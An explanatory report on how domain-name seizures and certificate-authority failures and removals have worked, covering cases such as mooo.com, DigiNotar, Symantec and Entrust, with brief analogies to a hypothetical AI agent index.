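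TorrentFreak says ICE sent its orders to registry operators, but FreeDNS blamed a suspension "at the registrar level" in a statement quoted in HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, announced that it had taken down ten domains and did not mention the other sites. It later said it was reviewing what had happened, according to Techdirt's *ICE Finally Admits It Totally Screwed Up* (2011).

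A smaller error took much longer to correct. In November 2010 ICE seized Dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog, because the record companies' trade association alleged that it linked to four unreleased tracks. The association had not yet backed up its claims when the deadline for a forfeiture case arrived, so the government secretly obtained three extensions from the court. The blog's lawyer couldn't oppose the extensions because he wasn't allowed to see them. ICE returned the name in December 2011 without bringing charges or giving a reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped get the court records unsealed, says that artists and labels had sent the blog many of the links.

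Two known errors among some 750 seizures don't show that most were wrong, but the government's record of complaints is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. ICE claimed that nobody had challenged a seizure, when the owners of five domain names had, according to Techdirt's *After Illegally Censoring Websites For Five Years On Bogus Copyright Charges* (2015). One of them got his domain name back after five years.

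American authorities seized bodog.com, the domain of a gambling business, even though its Canadian operators had registered the name through a company in Vancouver. A federal court in Maryland issued a warrant addressed to Verisign on 29 February 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada-Based Bodog.com Domain Name Seized in Maryland for Gambling Crimes* (2012). Verisign is based in Virginia, so the prosecutors didn't need a Canadian court. Geist (2012), a Canadian law professor, pointed out that owners had until then thought a foreign registrar and foreign servers would keep them outside American jurisdiction. *Uncle Sam* (2012) reports that Verisign declined to tell Wired how many such orders it had carried out.

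Maryland had a legitimate interest in the case, because the indictment concerned illegal bets in the state. But a registry operator can't confine a seizure to Maryland. Verisign's servers give everyone the same answer, so the warrant also cut off customers in countries where online betting was legal.

### Sanctions on certificates

When a CA revokes a certificate, the domain name still leads to the site, but browsers that check for revocation show a warning or refuse to connect. The owner can try another CA. Revocation is therefore a milder sanction than losing the name, unless every CA that browsers trust refuses the owner.

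Some Russian banks came close to that position in 2022. Western CAs revoked certificates belonging to sanctioned bodies, including the state-controlled bank VTB, and stopped selling to them. Ordinary Russian sites could still get certificates from foreign CAs that still served Russia. In March, Russia's digital ministry set up its own CA and offered free certificates to Russian organisations. The main Western browsers didn't add it to their root stores, but the Russian browser Yandex accepted it. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, later switched to the state's certificates and told customers to use a Russian browser or install the state's root certificate.

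The sanctions thus pushed Russians towards a CA that their government controls. Like other CAs, it can sign certificates for almost any site, including foreign mail services. If the state also controlled the connection, it could read the traffic of anyone who had installed the CA's root certificate. Kazakhstan had already tried to do this with its own certificate.

This is better evidence of retaliation by fragmentation than anything in the argument about .ru, because it happened. But the fragmentation was limited, because Russia needed an alternative only for the sites that had lost their certificates. Most of the web in Russia kept using ordinary CAs.

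### ICANN's rules on abuse

Fraud is the strongest case for intervention. A phishing site can steal passwords within hours of going online. Its owner may be anonymous, and its host may be in a country that ignores foreign police. The registrar is often the only company that outsiders can both identify and hold to a contract.

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registry operators to promptly stop or disrupt abuse when they have "actionable evidence", meaning enough information to make a reasonable judgement. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's governmental committee, reports that 80% of registries and 94% of registrars voted for the change.

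The contracts define abuse narrowly, as malware, networks of hijacked computers, phishing, tampering that sends people to fake sites, and spam that delivers any of these. They therefore give nobody a duty to act on gambling, copyright or propaganda, which were the issues in the cases of Bodog, Dajaz1 and Russia's state media respectively. Courts can still order action that the contracts don't require.

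Criminals often register domain names in bulk, but a registrar that removes one name doesn't have to look for the rest. In August 2026 a working group of GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic TLDs, proposed changing this. Under its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a registrar with good evidence against one name would have to check others that seem to belong to the same scheme. It could look for a shared account, similar spellings or common DNS servers. It would only have to search its own customers' names, so a criminal who spread names across several registrars would lose fewer of them.

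The proposal excludes names that criminals have hijacked from innocent owners or used without their knowledge. It also warns registrars that a shared reseller or privacy service doesn't prove a connection. These limits should prevent some mistakes. The group's charter had asked about remedies, but none of the eight recommendations gives owners a way to appeal. The NetBeacon Institute, which works on DNS abuse, had proposed a separate policy on appeals in 2025. By May 2026, according to the GAC briefing, the group thought existing procedures and laws offered relevant safeguards. Those procedures may mean a lawsuit, which would often cost a small business far more than its domain name.

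### What limited the mistakes

The mooo.com seizure ended within two days because thousands of people noticed it at once. Dajaz1 was a single blog, and its owner waited more than a year for its domain to be returned. Publicity can't replace a proper appeal procedure, since it worked in only one of these cases.

Notifying the owners first would probably have exposed both errors. FreeDNS could have explained that it shared mooo.com with thousands of strangers, and Dajaz1 could have shown who had supplied its links. In Weinstein, by contrast, ICANN received the writs before anything changed and could contest them, and .ir kept working through two years of litigation. A hearing before every seizure, which Techdirt wants, makes sense for gambling and copyright but would give a phisher time to empty more accounts. In urgent cases the registrar could suspend the name first, immediately tell the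 owner why, and let an independent person review the decision within days.

How many names an enforcement action affects depends on the layer where it is carried out. FreeDNS could have removed the one offending name under mooo.com, but the registry operator for .com could only redirect the whole domain. At the root, any change affects at least an entire TLD. It is therefore safer to start with whoever is closest to the content and move up only if that party refuses or can't be found. The Bodog warrant went straight to the registry operator, so the prosecutors did not have to persuade a Canadian court.

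If an agent index had a separate record for each agent, its operator could suspend a thief's invoicing agent without affecting other agents. If it instead had one record for a platform that hosts thousands of agents under a single domain, suspending that record could block them all, repeating the mooo.com error. A suspended record should look different from a missing one, and the operator's signed reply should include who ordered the suspension and how to contest it. Short expiry times would let a correction spread faster than it did for mooo.com.

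None of this would stop a court from ordering the index operator to remove an agent. Like Verisign, the operator would have to obey the courts of its home country, even when the agent's owner and customers were all in other countries.

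## How do certificate authorities fail?

A CA's mistakes can affect domains in any TLD, whereas a registry operator's affect only its own. Even if the supplier buys its certificate for example.org from a careful CA, a thief who breaks into a careless CA can sign another certificate for the same domain, and the payment agent's software will accept it. In *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put the number of CAs that browsers trusted in 2011 at about 600 and concluded that the whole system was as secure as the weakest of them.

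### The weakest link in numbers

Let p be the chance that a given CA lets an attacker obtain a false certificate in a given year. If n CAs have the same p and fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Trusted CAs | Chance of at least one failure if p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one failure if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
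| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 600 | 45.1% | 99.8% |

The values of p are illustrative, because nobody knows the true figure. Failures also probably aren't independent, since CAs run similar software and one attacker can target several of them. Linked failures tend to cluster in some years and leave others with none, so the formula probably overstates the chance of at least one failure in a given year. Even if failures are linked, that chance can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, which is 60% for 600 CAs at 0.1% each.

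Some CAs are also more likely to fail than others. If one CA has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that at least one CA fails is 20% or more, however reliable the others are. Removing the few worst CAs can therefore help more than slightly improving all the rest. An agent that accepts claims from hundreds of issuers would face the same problem, unless it limited what each issuer could vouch for.

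### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a joint venture of Dutch notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates, certificates for legally binding signatures, and certificates for the Dutch government's online services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, gave the first findings within a week, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later.

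The intruder entered on 17 June 2011 through DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known flaws. The intruder then moved into the office network and, on 1 July, reached the part of the network that held the eight CA servers. These were in a heavily protected room and had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder tunnelled to them through other machines. Prins found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one weak administrator password opened them all. The servers he examined had no antivirus software.

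DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module that doesn't let anyone copy them. Staff had to switch on each key with a smartcard before the CA software could use it. But some of DigiNotar's CAs were signing their lists of revoked certificates automatically, which they could do only if their keys were on. Anyone in control of the CA software could tell the module to sign with those keys, so the intruder didn't need to steal them.

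The intruder signed the first false certificate on 10 July, after eight days of failed attempts. Fox-IT eventually listed 531 false certificates. Of these, 344 were for domain names, including those of Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mossad. The other 187 carried names based on those of rival CAs, such as "Thawte Root CA", but Prins believed they were ordinary certificates that could not be used to sign others.

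DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff repaired it on 19 July, it exposed the false certificates. The company revoked 128 of them at once, another 129 two days later and 75 more on 27 July. It told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government, even after finding on 28 July that someone in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates was still valid. Linux Today's *Fraudulent SSL Cert for Google Revoked* reports that DigiNotar's parent company, Vasco, later said an outside audit had concluded that all the false certificates had been revoked. DigiNotar had missed at least one, for *.google.com, which covers Gmail and most other Google services. Its serial number was not in the company's records.

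Large-scale interception using the false Google certificate began on 4 August. To use the certificate, the attackers had to bring people to a false site, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues think they did this by feeding false addresses to resolvers, much as Kashpureff had in 1997. The traffic rose in peaks and then suddenly dropped, as it would if resolvers were discarding the false addresses when they expired. The attackers could read a victim's mail, copy the cookie that kept the victim logged in, and reset passwords on other services.

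Browsers can check with a CA whether one of its certificates is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number it had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing, because the technical standard prescribed that response. It returned "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times. Fox-IT used the log of these queries to estimate the number of victims. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, and 95% of them came from Iran. Most of the rest seem to have come through privacy tools such as Tor, which Iranians may well have been using. The number of people is uncertain, since several can share an address, one person can use many, and some old browsers never sent a query.

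On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted on a Google support forum about a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to sign for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August, 41 days after the company discovered the break-in. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

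The intruder left a Persian slogan in a script on one of DigiNotar's CA servers, and investigators had found the same slogan after an attack on another CA, Comodo, that March. Fox-IT also traced several connections to addresses in Iran. A hacker claimed both attacks and called the one on DigiNotar punishment for the Dutch army's failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, wrote that Fox-IT had confirmed his claims, but the slogan only links the two break-ins and doesn't show whether he worked alone or who intercepted the Iranian traffic.

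**Removal.** In Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, Firefox engineering head Johnathan Nightingale gave three reasons for no longer trusting the whole company. DigiNotar had failed to warn Mozilla, although some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Attackers were using the certificates. And nobody could say how many existed, so Mozilla couldn't just block a list of them. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted parts of the logs. The Register (2011) reported that Google had also made Chrome block every DigiNotar certificate.

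The Dutch government asked Mozilla to spare the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's own root, because it believed a separate system produced them. Mozilla agreed. By 2 September, Fox-IT had found that the intruder had reached that system too. Early on 3 September, the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over running the company. Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad* reports that the interior minister told citizens not to log in to government sites until the sites had new certificates. More than seven million people used the national login system, according to Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 247 Digital Certificates, But Worries Linger*.

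Replacing the certificates took weeks. Microsoft delayed its own block in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. Fox-IT could not examine two of DigiNotar's systems because the tax and customs service couldn't do without them. Frantzen (2011), *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*, reports that about 4,200 certificates for legally binding signatures were also in use. According to OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), a decision by the Dutch telecoms regulator, associations of notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep theirs until they had new ones. They lost on 27 September. A court had already declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the post on Google's forum.

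### Resellers, lent keys and hidden owners

**Comodo, 2011.** Comodo let some of its resellers check applicants and order certificates on their behalf. In March 2011 an attacker took over one reseller's account. Bassill's *DigiNotar* reports that nine false certificates were obtained through an Italian reseller. The certificates were for sites including Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla. Comodo noticed within hours, revoked them and told the browser makers. Because the attacker had used the normal ordering system, Comodo had a record of all nine, and browsers could block them individually. A CA that relies on resellers this way is only as careful as its least careful reseller, and ENISA noted that large CAs had hundreds of resellers.

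**TurkTrust, 2011 to 2012.** In August 2011 this Turkish CA mistakenly gave two customers certificates that could sign certificates for any website, instead of ordinary website certificates. One customer, Ankara's public transport authority, later installed its certificate on a firewall that inspected encrypted traffic by signing substitute certificates for the sites people visited. Chrome detected a substitute certificate for Google in December 2012. The transport authority seems to have been monitoring its own network, but for sixteen months it could have impersonated almost any site.

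CNNIC, the Chinese agency that runs the .cn TLD, was also a CA. In March 2015 it deliberately gave the same power to an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, by issuing it a signing certificate for a test. MCS had agreed to sign only for domains it had registered, but CNNIC had put no technical restriction in the certificate to enforce this. MCS installed the certificate on a firewall, which then signed certificates for Google's domains.

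**WoSign and StartCom, 2016.** CAs had agreed to stop using SHA-1 at the end of 2015. It was an ageing signature method that forgers were likely to defeat. WoSign, a Chinese CA, kept signing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 for customers whose equipment couldn't handle the replacement, and dated about 60 of them December 2015 so that browsers would accept them. It had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, in November 2015 without telling Mozilla, whose rules required it to. StartCom then issued backdated certificates too. The companies' representatives denied the backdating and the takeover until Mozilla had enough evidence to prove them. Neither company had been hacked, so stronger security would not have prevented this.

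**TrustCor, 2022.** Two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, found that TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, shared officers with a company that had paid app developers to include code that secretly collected user data. They also found links to an American contractor that had sold interception equipment to government agencies. TrustCor denied any wrongdoing, and nobody produced a false certificate that it had signed. The case against it rested on motive and opportunity, because a surveillance company with influence over a CA could have it sign false certificates for any site the company's clients wanted to watch. A false certificate used against only a few targets might never be discovered, so the lack of known victims was only modest evidence in TrustCor's favour.

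### Who found the faults

| CA | Fault | Who found it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Intruder on the CA servers | DigiNotar, then a Chrome user in Iran | 9 days, and 49 for the Google certificate |
| Comodo | Hijacked reseller account | Comodo | Hours |
| TurkTrust | Signing power given by mistake | Chrome | 16 months |
| CNNIC | Signing power lent without limits | Google | Days |
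| WoSign and StartCom | Backdating and a concealed takeover | Outside researchers and browser staff | 8 to 10 months |
| TrustCor | Links to surveillance companies | Two academics | About 5 years after Mozilla admitted it |

Google helped expose three of these cases because the false certificates were for its own sites and its browser, Chrome, could check them. If DigiNotar's intruder had used only a certificate for a Dutch bank, Chrome would have accepted it like every other browser. CAs have probably failed more often than the known cases suggest, particularly in attacks on sites without such checks. Public certificate logs have since let other site owners look for false certificates.

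### What the audits were worth

All seven CAs had passed audits, and no auditor exposed the fault in any of these cases. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified on 1 November 2010 that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates met European standards, including those for extended validation, the stricter check of an organisation's legal identity. The certification was valid for three years, subject to a yearly check, and the break-in came less than eight months after it took effect. When TurkTrust passed an audit in November 2011, the two customers already held the certificates it had issued to them by mistake.

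The fact that failed CAs had passed audits is weaker evidence against audits than it looks, because browser makers admit only CAs that have passed one. Nearly every CA that fails will therefore have passed an audit, even if audits prevent many failures, and there is no comparable group of unaudited CAs with which to compare failure rates.

DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee argued to OPTA that no auditor had ever objected to putting all the CA servers in one Windows domain. OPTA replied that an auditor's silence doesn't prove that a measure meets the standard, and it found that DigiNotar had broken the standard's rules on limiting access and separating roles. So the standard covered the weakness, and the auditors either missed it or didn't report it. The website certificates had even less supervision, because OPTA oversaw only the certificates for legal signatures. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar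 breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) pointed out that CAs could sell website certificates as long as they met the browser makers' conditions.

In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, posted on Mozilla's policy forum, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers. Kathleen Wilson, who managed Mozilla's list of CAs, replied that Mozilla had not yet decided. Others in the discussion saw three possible explanations: the standard had gaps, DigiNotar had deceived its auditors, or the auditors had done a bad job. Mozilla couldn't tell which was right because the auditors' public statement was only about a page long. Schultze suggested requiring CAs to publish more of the full report.

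Publishing audit reports only helps if somebody acts on them. A former auditor in the same discussion said of an earlier failure at Comodo, from about 2008, that the audit report had described the problem "in black & white" but nobody had acted on it. Lucas Adamski proposed penalizing auditors instead. If a CA suffered a break-in after passing an audit, Mozilla would refuse its auditor's work for six months, then for twelve months after a second case, and permanently after a third. That would give auditors, whom the CAs choose and pay, a reason to look harder. But a skilled attacker can break into a well-run CA that an honest auditor approved, and strict penalties might leave few firms willing to do the work. In 2016 Mozilla did stop accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

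Even a thorough audit would have missed some of these faults, because auditors mainly test whether a CA follows its stated procedures. TrustCor could have followed all of its procedures and still had owners with an interest in surveillance.

### Why customers didn't punish weak CAs

The supplier would gain very little by choosing a safer CA. Its site would look the same in a browser, and a thief could still go to a weaker CA. ENISA argued that websites have little reason to pay for better CAs because visitors can't choose which CAs protect them. The people harmed by DigiNotar's failure were mostly Iranians using Gmail. Neither they nor Google were DigiNotar's customers, so neither could respond by switching to another CA.

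Daniel Veditz of Mozilla wrote in the comments on Nightingale's post that DigiNotar's certificates cost about a thousand euros each, so the race to the lowest price that some people blamed doesn't fit DigiNotar. Buyers who are willing to pay for security still need a way to recognise it, and DigiNotar had the same kind of audit certificate as its competitors.

Comodo stayed in every major root store after its own breach, and its market share had grown by 2015. ENISA estimated that Comodo held about a quarter of the world market in 2011, and suggested that a CA of that size might be too large to fail, since removing it would have broken secure connections to a great many sites. A commenter on Nightingale's post defended the leniency, arguing that Comodo had reported its breach quickly and that removing it anyway would have taught other CAs to hide theirs. DigiNotar was both small and secretive,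 so comparing the two cases can't separate the effect of size from that of honesty. Browser makers later withdrew trust from Symantec and Entrust, both much bigger than DigiNotar, so size gives at most limited protection.

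## Who can remove a certificate authority, and who checks that power?

A browser maker can end a CA's business with public websites without asking a court, a regulator or the CA's customers. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft keep the root stores, or lists of trusted CAs, that most browsers and devices use. Each has a root programme, a team that applies a set of rules to decide which CAs its store contains. Site owners need certificates that work in every major browser, so few would buy from a CA that had been removed from any one of these stores.

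### The rules and who enforces them

Mozilla reserves the right to remove a certificate authority (CA) "at any time and for any reason". It doesn't have to explain why it accepts or refuses an application, though it considers them in public and charges no fee. It promises to publicise the removal of any CA that breaks the rules. A CA that objects can appeal only to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders.

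Google claims similar discretion for Chrome, which has had its own root programme since 2022. The *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA to offer Chrome's users value that outweighs the risk of trusting it, and the main evidence of value is how widely people use its certificates. A large CA can meet that test more easily than a small national one.

CAs and browser makers agree on shared rules, the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum, but CAs can't stop a browser maker from adding a stricter rule of its own. A proposal passes in the Forum if two-thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting browser makers support it. In 2019 all seven browser makers that voted wanted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, but most of the CAs voted against the proposal and it failed. The next year, Apple announced that it would reject new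 certificates valid for longer than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the CAs had to comply. In April 2025, as Encryption Consulting reports, the Forum approved a schedule that will bring the maximum down to 47 days, and no CA voted against it.

A CA that breaks a rule must publish an incident report, normally in Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can question the CA. The report must explain what went wrong and why, list the affected certificates and set dates for the repairs. According to Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident*, the speed and quality of the response significantly affect Mozilla's confidence in a CA. That gives a CA some reason to be frank, though the reports also supply most of the evidence for removing it.

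Mozilla is also tightening its rules on audits. The brief public statements that audits produce drew criticism after DigiNotar's collapse. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced that, for audit periods starting from July 2027, each website CA must get a detailed report of what its auditor tested and found. Mozilla can demand a copy within 30 days, but the CA doesn't have to publish it.

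### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec bought Verisign's certificate business in 2010 and also owned the Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands. At the start of 2015, its certificates made up more than 30% of the valid ones on the web.

In September 2015 Google discovered from public certificate logs that Symantec staff had signed a certificate for google.com during a test, without Google's knowledge. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible and reported 23 test certificates for domains belonging to Google, Opera and three other organisations. Google's engineers found more within minutes by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

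In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, posted a list of further suspect certificates on Mozilla's policy forum. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that some were for domains whose owners had not requested them. Symantec counted 127 mis-issued certificates. In March, Google put the number at 30,000 or more, a figure Symantec called exaggerated and misleading.

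Symantec counted the 127 certificates it had identified as wrong, while Google counted the 30,000 issued through partner companies that Symantec had allowed to check applicants. Google no longer considered those checks reliable. Many of the 30,000 were probably correct, so Symantec was right that Google had not proved 30,000 mis-issuances. But a CA is supposed to assure people that somebody has checked, and Symantec couldn't give that assurance for these certificates. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) adds that Symantec had known about security deficiencies at the partners for some time.

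**The staged removal.** Google first proposed that Chrome stop displaying Symantec's extended validation and reject its older certificates in steps. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives the first limits as 33 months in June 2017, 27 in August and 21 in September. After four months of public argument, Google settled on a slower plan:

1. An independent company would take over issuance by 1 December 2017, and Chrome would reject anything that Symantec's old system signed after that date.
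2. In April 2018 Chrome 66 would reject certificates issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk. They also predated Google's logging requirement.
3. In October 2018 Chrome 70 would reject nearly all the rest.

Symantec chose DigiCert, a rival CA, to run the new system. It then sold DigiCert its whole certificate business for $950 million in cash and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned site owners who had not replaced their certificates that their sites would stop working in Chrome. Some owners had to replace them twice, because Symantec's old system had issued their first replacement. Mozilla postponed the final stage of its distrust of Symantec in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used Symantec certificates.

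The removal took 21 months from Ayer's post. Meanwhile, browsers kept trusting certificates from a system in which Google had lost confidence. Still, the browser makers removed Verisign's former certificate business from their trusted lists, while ICANN has never managed to remove Verisign from .com. No contract guaranteed Symantec's renewal, and a site owner could change CAs without changing its domain name.

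### Entrust, 2024

*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes Entrust as one of the oldest CAs, with persistent problems going back to 2020. In 2020, Entrust reported 395 certificates that gave "NA" as the customer's state or province. In 2024, it reported more than 26,000 that lacked a required link to its policies. At first it kept issuing such certificates and declined to revoke them. Nobody had hacked Entrust, and the missing link didn't let anyone impersonate a site.

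Ben Wilson, who manages Mozilla's root store, gave Entrust until 7 June 2024 to publish a plan for restoring trust. Google announced its decision on 27 June, after Entrust had submitted two reports. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) set out Google's case with 36 numbered references. He accused Entrust of breaking some rules wilfully, reporting incidents late and blaming others, and complained that its new promises resembled earlier ones it had not kept.

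Mozilla reached the same conclusion a month later. Wilson (2024) found in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's commitments were no different in substance from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates* gives cut-off dates of 11 November for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla.

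In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the Forum's rules and called the later errors "non-security related". That was fair for the missing link, but Entrust's reluctance to revoke was more serious. Outsiders can check whether a CA revokes certificates when the rules require it, but not how well it protects its keys. If a CA won't revoke certificates over a harmless mistake, it may also hesitate when the mistake is dangerous.

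Entrust stayed in the market by arranging to check customers' identities for another CA, SSL.com, which would validate the domains and issue the certificates. In 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo.

### Why a large CA can now be removed

Symantec's customers had to replace certificates that had not expired, but Entrust's customers did not, because Chrome and Firefox rejected only Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off date. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that Chrome checks the signed timestamps that public logs give each certificate they record, and shows a warning if the earliest one is after the cut-off. A certificate authority can't get around this check by writing a false date on a certificate, because it can't forge the log's signature.

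Mozilla relied on the issue date that the CA had written in each certificate. Ayer points out in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that a CA could easily backdate a certificate, as WoSign did in 2016. Firefox did not yet require certificates to be in public logs, so the backdating might go unnoticed. In his view, the method adds almost no security but is a good way to retire a CA that poses no immediate danger. Certificates could last 398 days at most, so every certificate issued on or before Mozilla's cut-off would have expired by 2 January 2026. Mozilla could then delete Entrust's roots without breaking any site.

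Rejecting only a CA's new certificates weakens its bargaining position with browser makers. If removing a CA would break thousands of sites at once, users will blame the browser, so the CA can expect the browser maker to hold back. If existing certificates keep working, the CA suffers most of the harm because it loses its future sales. This method wouldn't have worked for DigiNotar, whose false certificates were already in use.

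A cut-off date also works badly outside browsers, because much other software uses a copy of Mozilla's list in a format that has no place for one. Suppose the supplier had bought an Entrust certificate in October 2024. Chrome and Firefox would have accepted it until it expired. The payment agent isn't a browser, so it might have used a copy that left Entrust out and refused to connect to the supplier. Or it might have used a copy that kept Entrust in and accepted even certificates issued after the cut-off.

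### The removals of 2025 and 2026

| CA | Last issue date Chrome accepts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust | 11 November 2024 | Repeated breaches and broken promises |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | 31 July 2025 | "Patterns of concerning behavior" |
| Firmaprofesional (Spain) | 30 September 2026 | One root served websites and other uses |

Google explained its 2025 decision in less detail than its decision about Entrust. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) refers to a loss of integrity over the past year but doesn't list individual breaches. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* treats the case as another example of CAs failing to learn a familiar lesson. The incident reports were public, but readers had to work out which ones had led to the decision.

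Google removed Firmaprofesional under a general rule. Since 15 June 2026, a root in Chrome's store may serve only websites, because other uses bring different rules and risks. Firmaprofesional's root also covered services such as timestamping. The company's incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), lists seven intermediate CAs that broke the rule, none of which had issued a website certificate. Google had found six, and the company added the seventh. The company also admitted that it had twice failed to comment on drafts of the policy and had twice confirmed it would comply. It accepted removal and now issues its website certificates through DigiCert.

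Chrome applied the same rule to DigiCert. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) lists three roots whose new certificates Chrome would stop accepting on 1 July 2026. Even a neutral rule can favour large CAs. DigiCert could stay in the market because it had other roots to use, while Firmaprofesional gave up issuing website certificates from its own system.

### Who judges the browser makers?

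All four root programmes belong to American organisations, yet they decide which CAs work in Taiwan, Hungary and Spain. Governments can't vote in the programmes, and a removed CA can't appeal through anything like ICANN's Independent Review Process. The objection is that people outside the United States have no formal say, even when the CA serves their own public bodies. The record doesn't show a simple national bias, since two of the removed CAs, Symantec and Entrust, were American.

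Google also has a conflict of interest, because it runs a CA, Google Trust Services, that competes with the CAs it judges for Chrome. When Google ended Chrome's trust in Symantec, it exempted a few intermediate CAs that chained to Symantec's roots but weren't run by Symantec, including one of Google's own and others belonging to Apple. It had good reasons, since Symantec didn't control their keys and they were audited separately, but Google had a stake in the decision. Mozilla isn't wholly disinterested either, because it helped found Let's Encrypt, the largest free CA.

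Defenders of the system point first to its openness. Symantec and Entrust could answer the charges in public, and outsiders could check the evidence. In Symantec's case, public debate led Google to give site owners more than six months longer than it had first proposed. Openness is a weaker check on the final decision, which each browser maker makes alone.

If Google wrongly keeps a bad CA, Mozilla or Apple can still remove it and protect their own users, but they can't save a good CA that Google wrongly removes, because few site owners will buy a certificate that Chrome rejects. The programmes also influence each other. When Wilson announced Mozilla's date for distrusting Entrust, Mike Shaver, a former Mozilla executive, asked why it differed from Google's, since matching dates would be easier for site owners.

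The best argument for letting browser makers decide is that their own users suffer when a CA fails, as Google's did after the DigiNotar break-in. That gives browser makers a stronger motive to be strict than CAs have, or the auditors CAs pay. But it doesn't give users a legal right to a good decision, and it gives browser makers much less reason to worry about removing a small CA unfairly.

Companies can overrule Chrome on their own machines by installing a removed CA's root certificate. A government can also ask people to install one, but a public website can't realistically ask that of its visitors.

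### Kazakhstan's certificate, 2019 and 2020

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a root certificate from the state, which let the providers read the customers' traffic. Böck, citing the research group Censored Planet, reports that the interception affected only certain domains, including Google services, Facebook and Twitter.

Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate that August. VentureBeat quotes Mozilla's statement that Firefox would reject it "even if the user has installed it". This went further than removing a CA from the root store, because it overrode a choice users had made on their own computers. Mozilla and Google still allow employers to install a certificate to inspect traffic on their own networks. Google objected to using this method on the public internet.

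The first attempt had ended before the browser makers blocked its certificate. The EFF reports that the government had already announced a halt, calling the programme a successful pilot, and that monitoring showed no interception after the first week of August. The block made that certificate useless for a second attempt. In December 2020 the government tried again with a new one, and this time Microsoft joined the other three browser makers in blocking it.

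Mozilla (2020) acknowledged that people who installed Kazakhstan's certificate were choosing to trust it, but argued that the certificate undermined their security. The choice was hardly free, because people who refused could lose access to popular foreign sites. Kazakhstan had no widely used browser of its own to fall back on, whereas Russia had Yandex's in 2022.

### The fight over Article 45

The European Union tried to limit the browser makers' power by law. Since 2014 its eIDAS regulation has provided for "qualified" website certificates, which name the person or company behind a site. National authorities supervise the providers that issue them. Browsers didn't have to recognise these certificates, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed amending Article 45 to require this and to make browsers display the owner's identity.

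The European Commission argued that people should be able to see who runs a website. It also wanted browsers to accept providers that had met the EU's legal standards, which would give public authorities a say in decisions that foreign companies had made under private rules. This would address the complaint about American control, but public supervision has failed before, as with DigiNotar's certificates for legal signatures.

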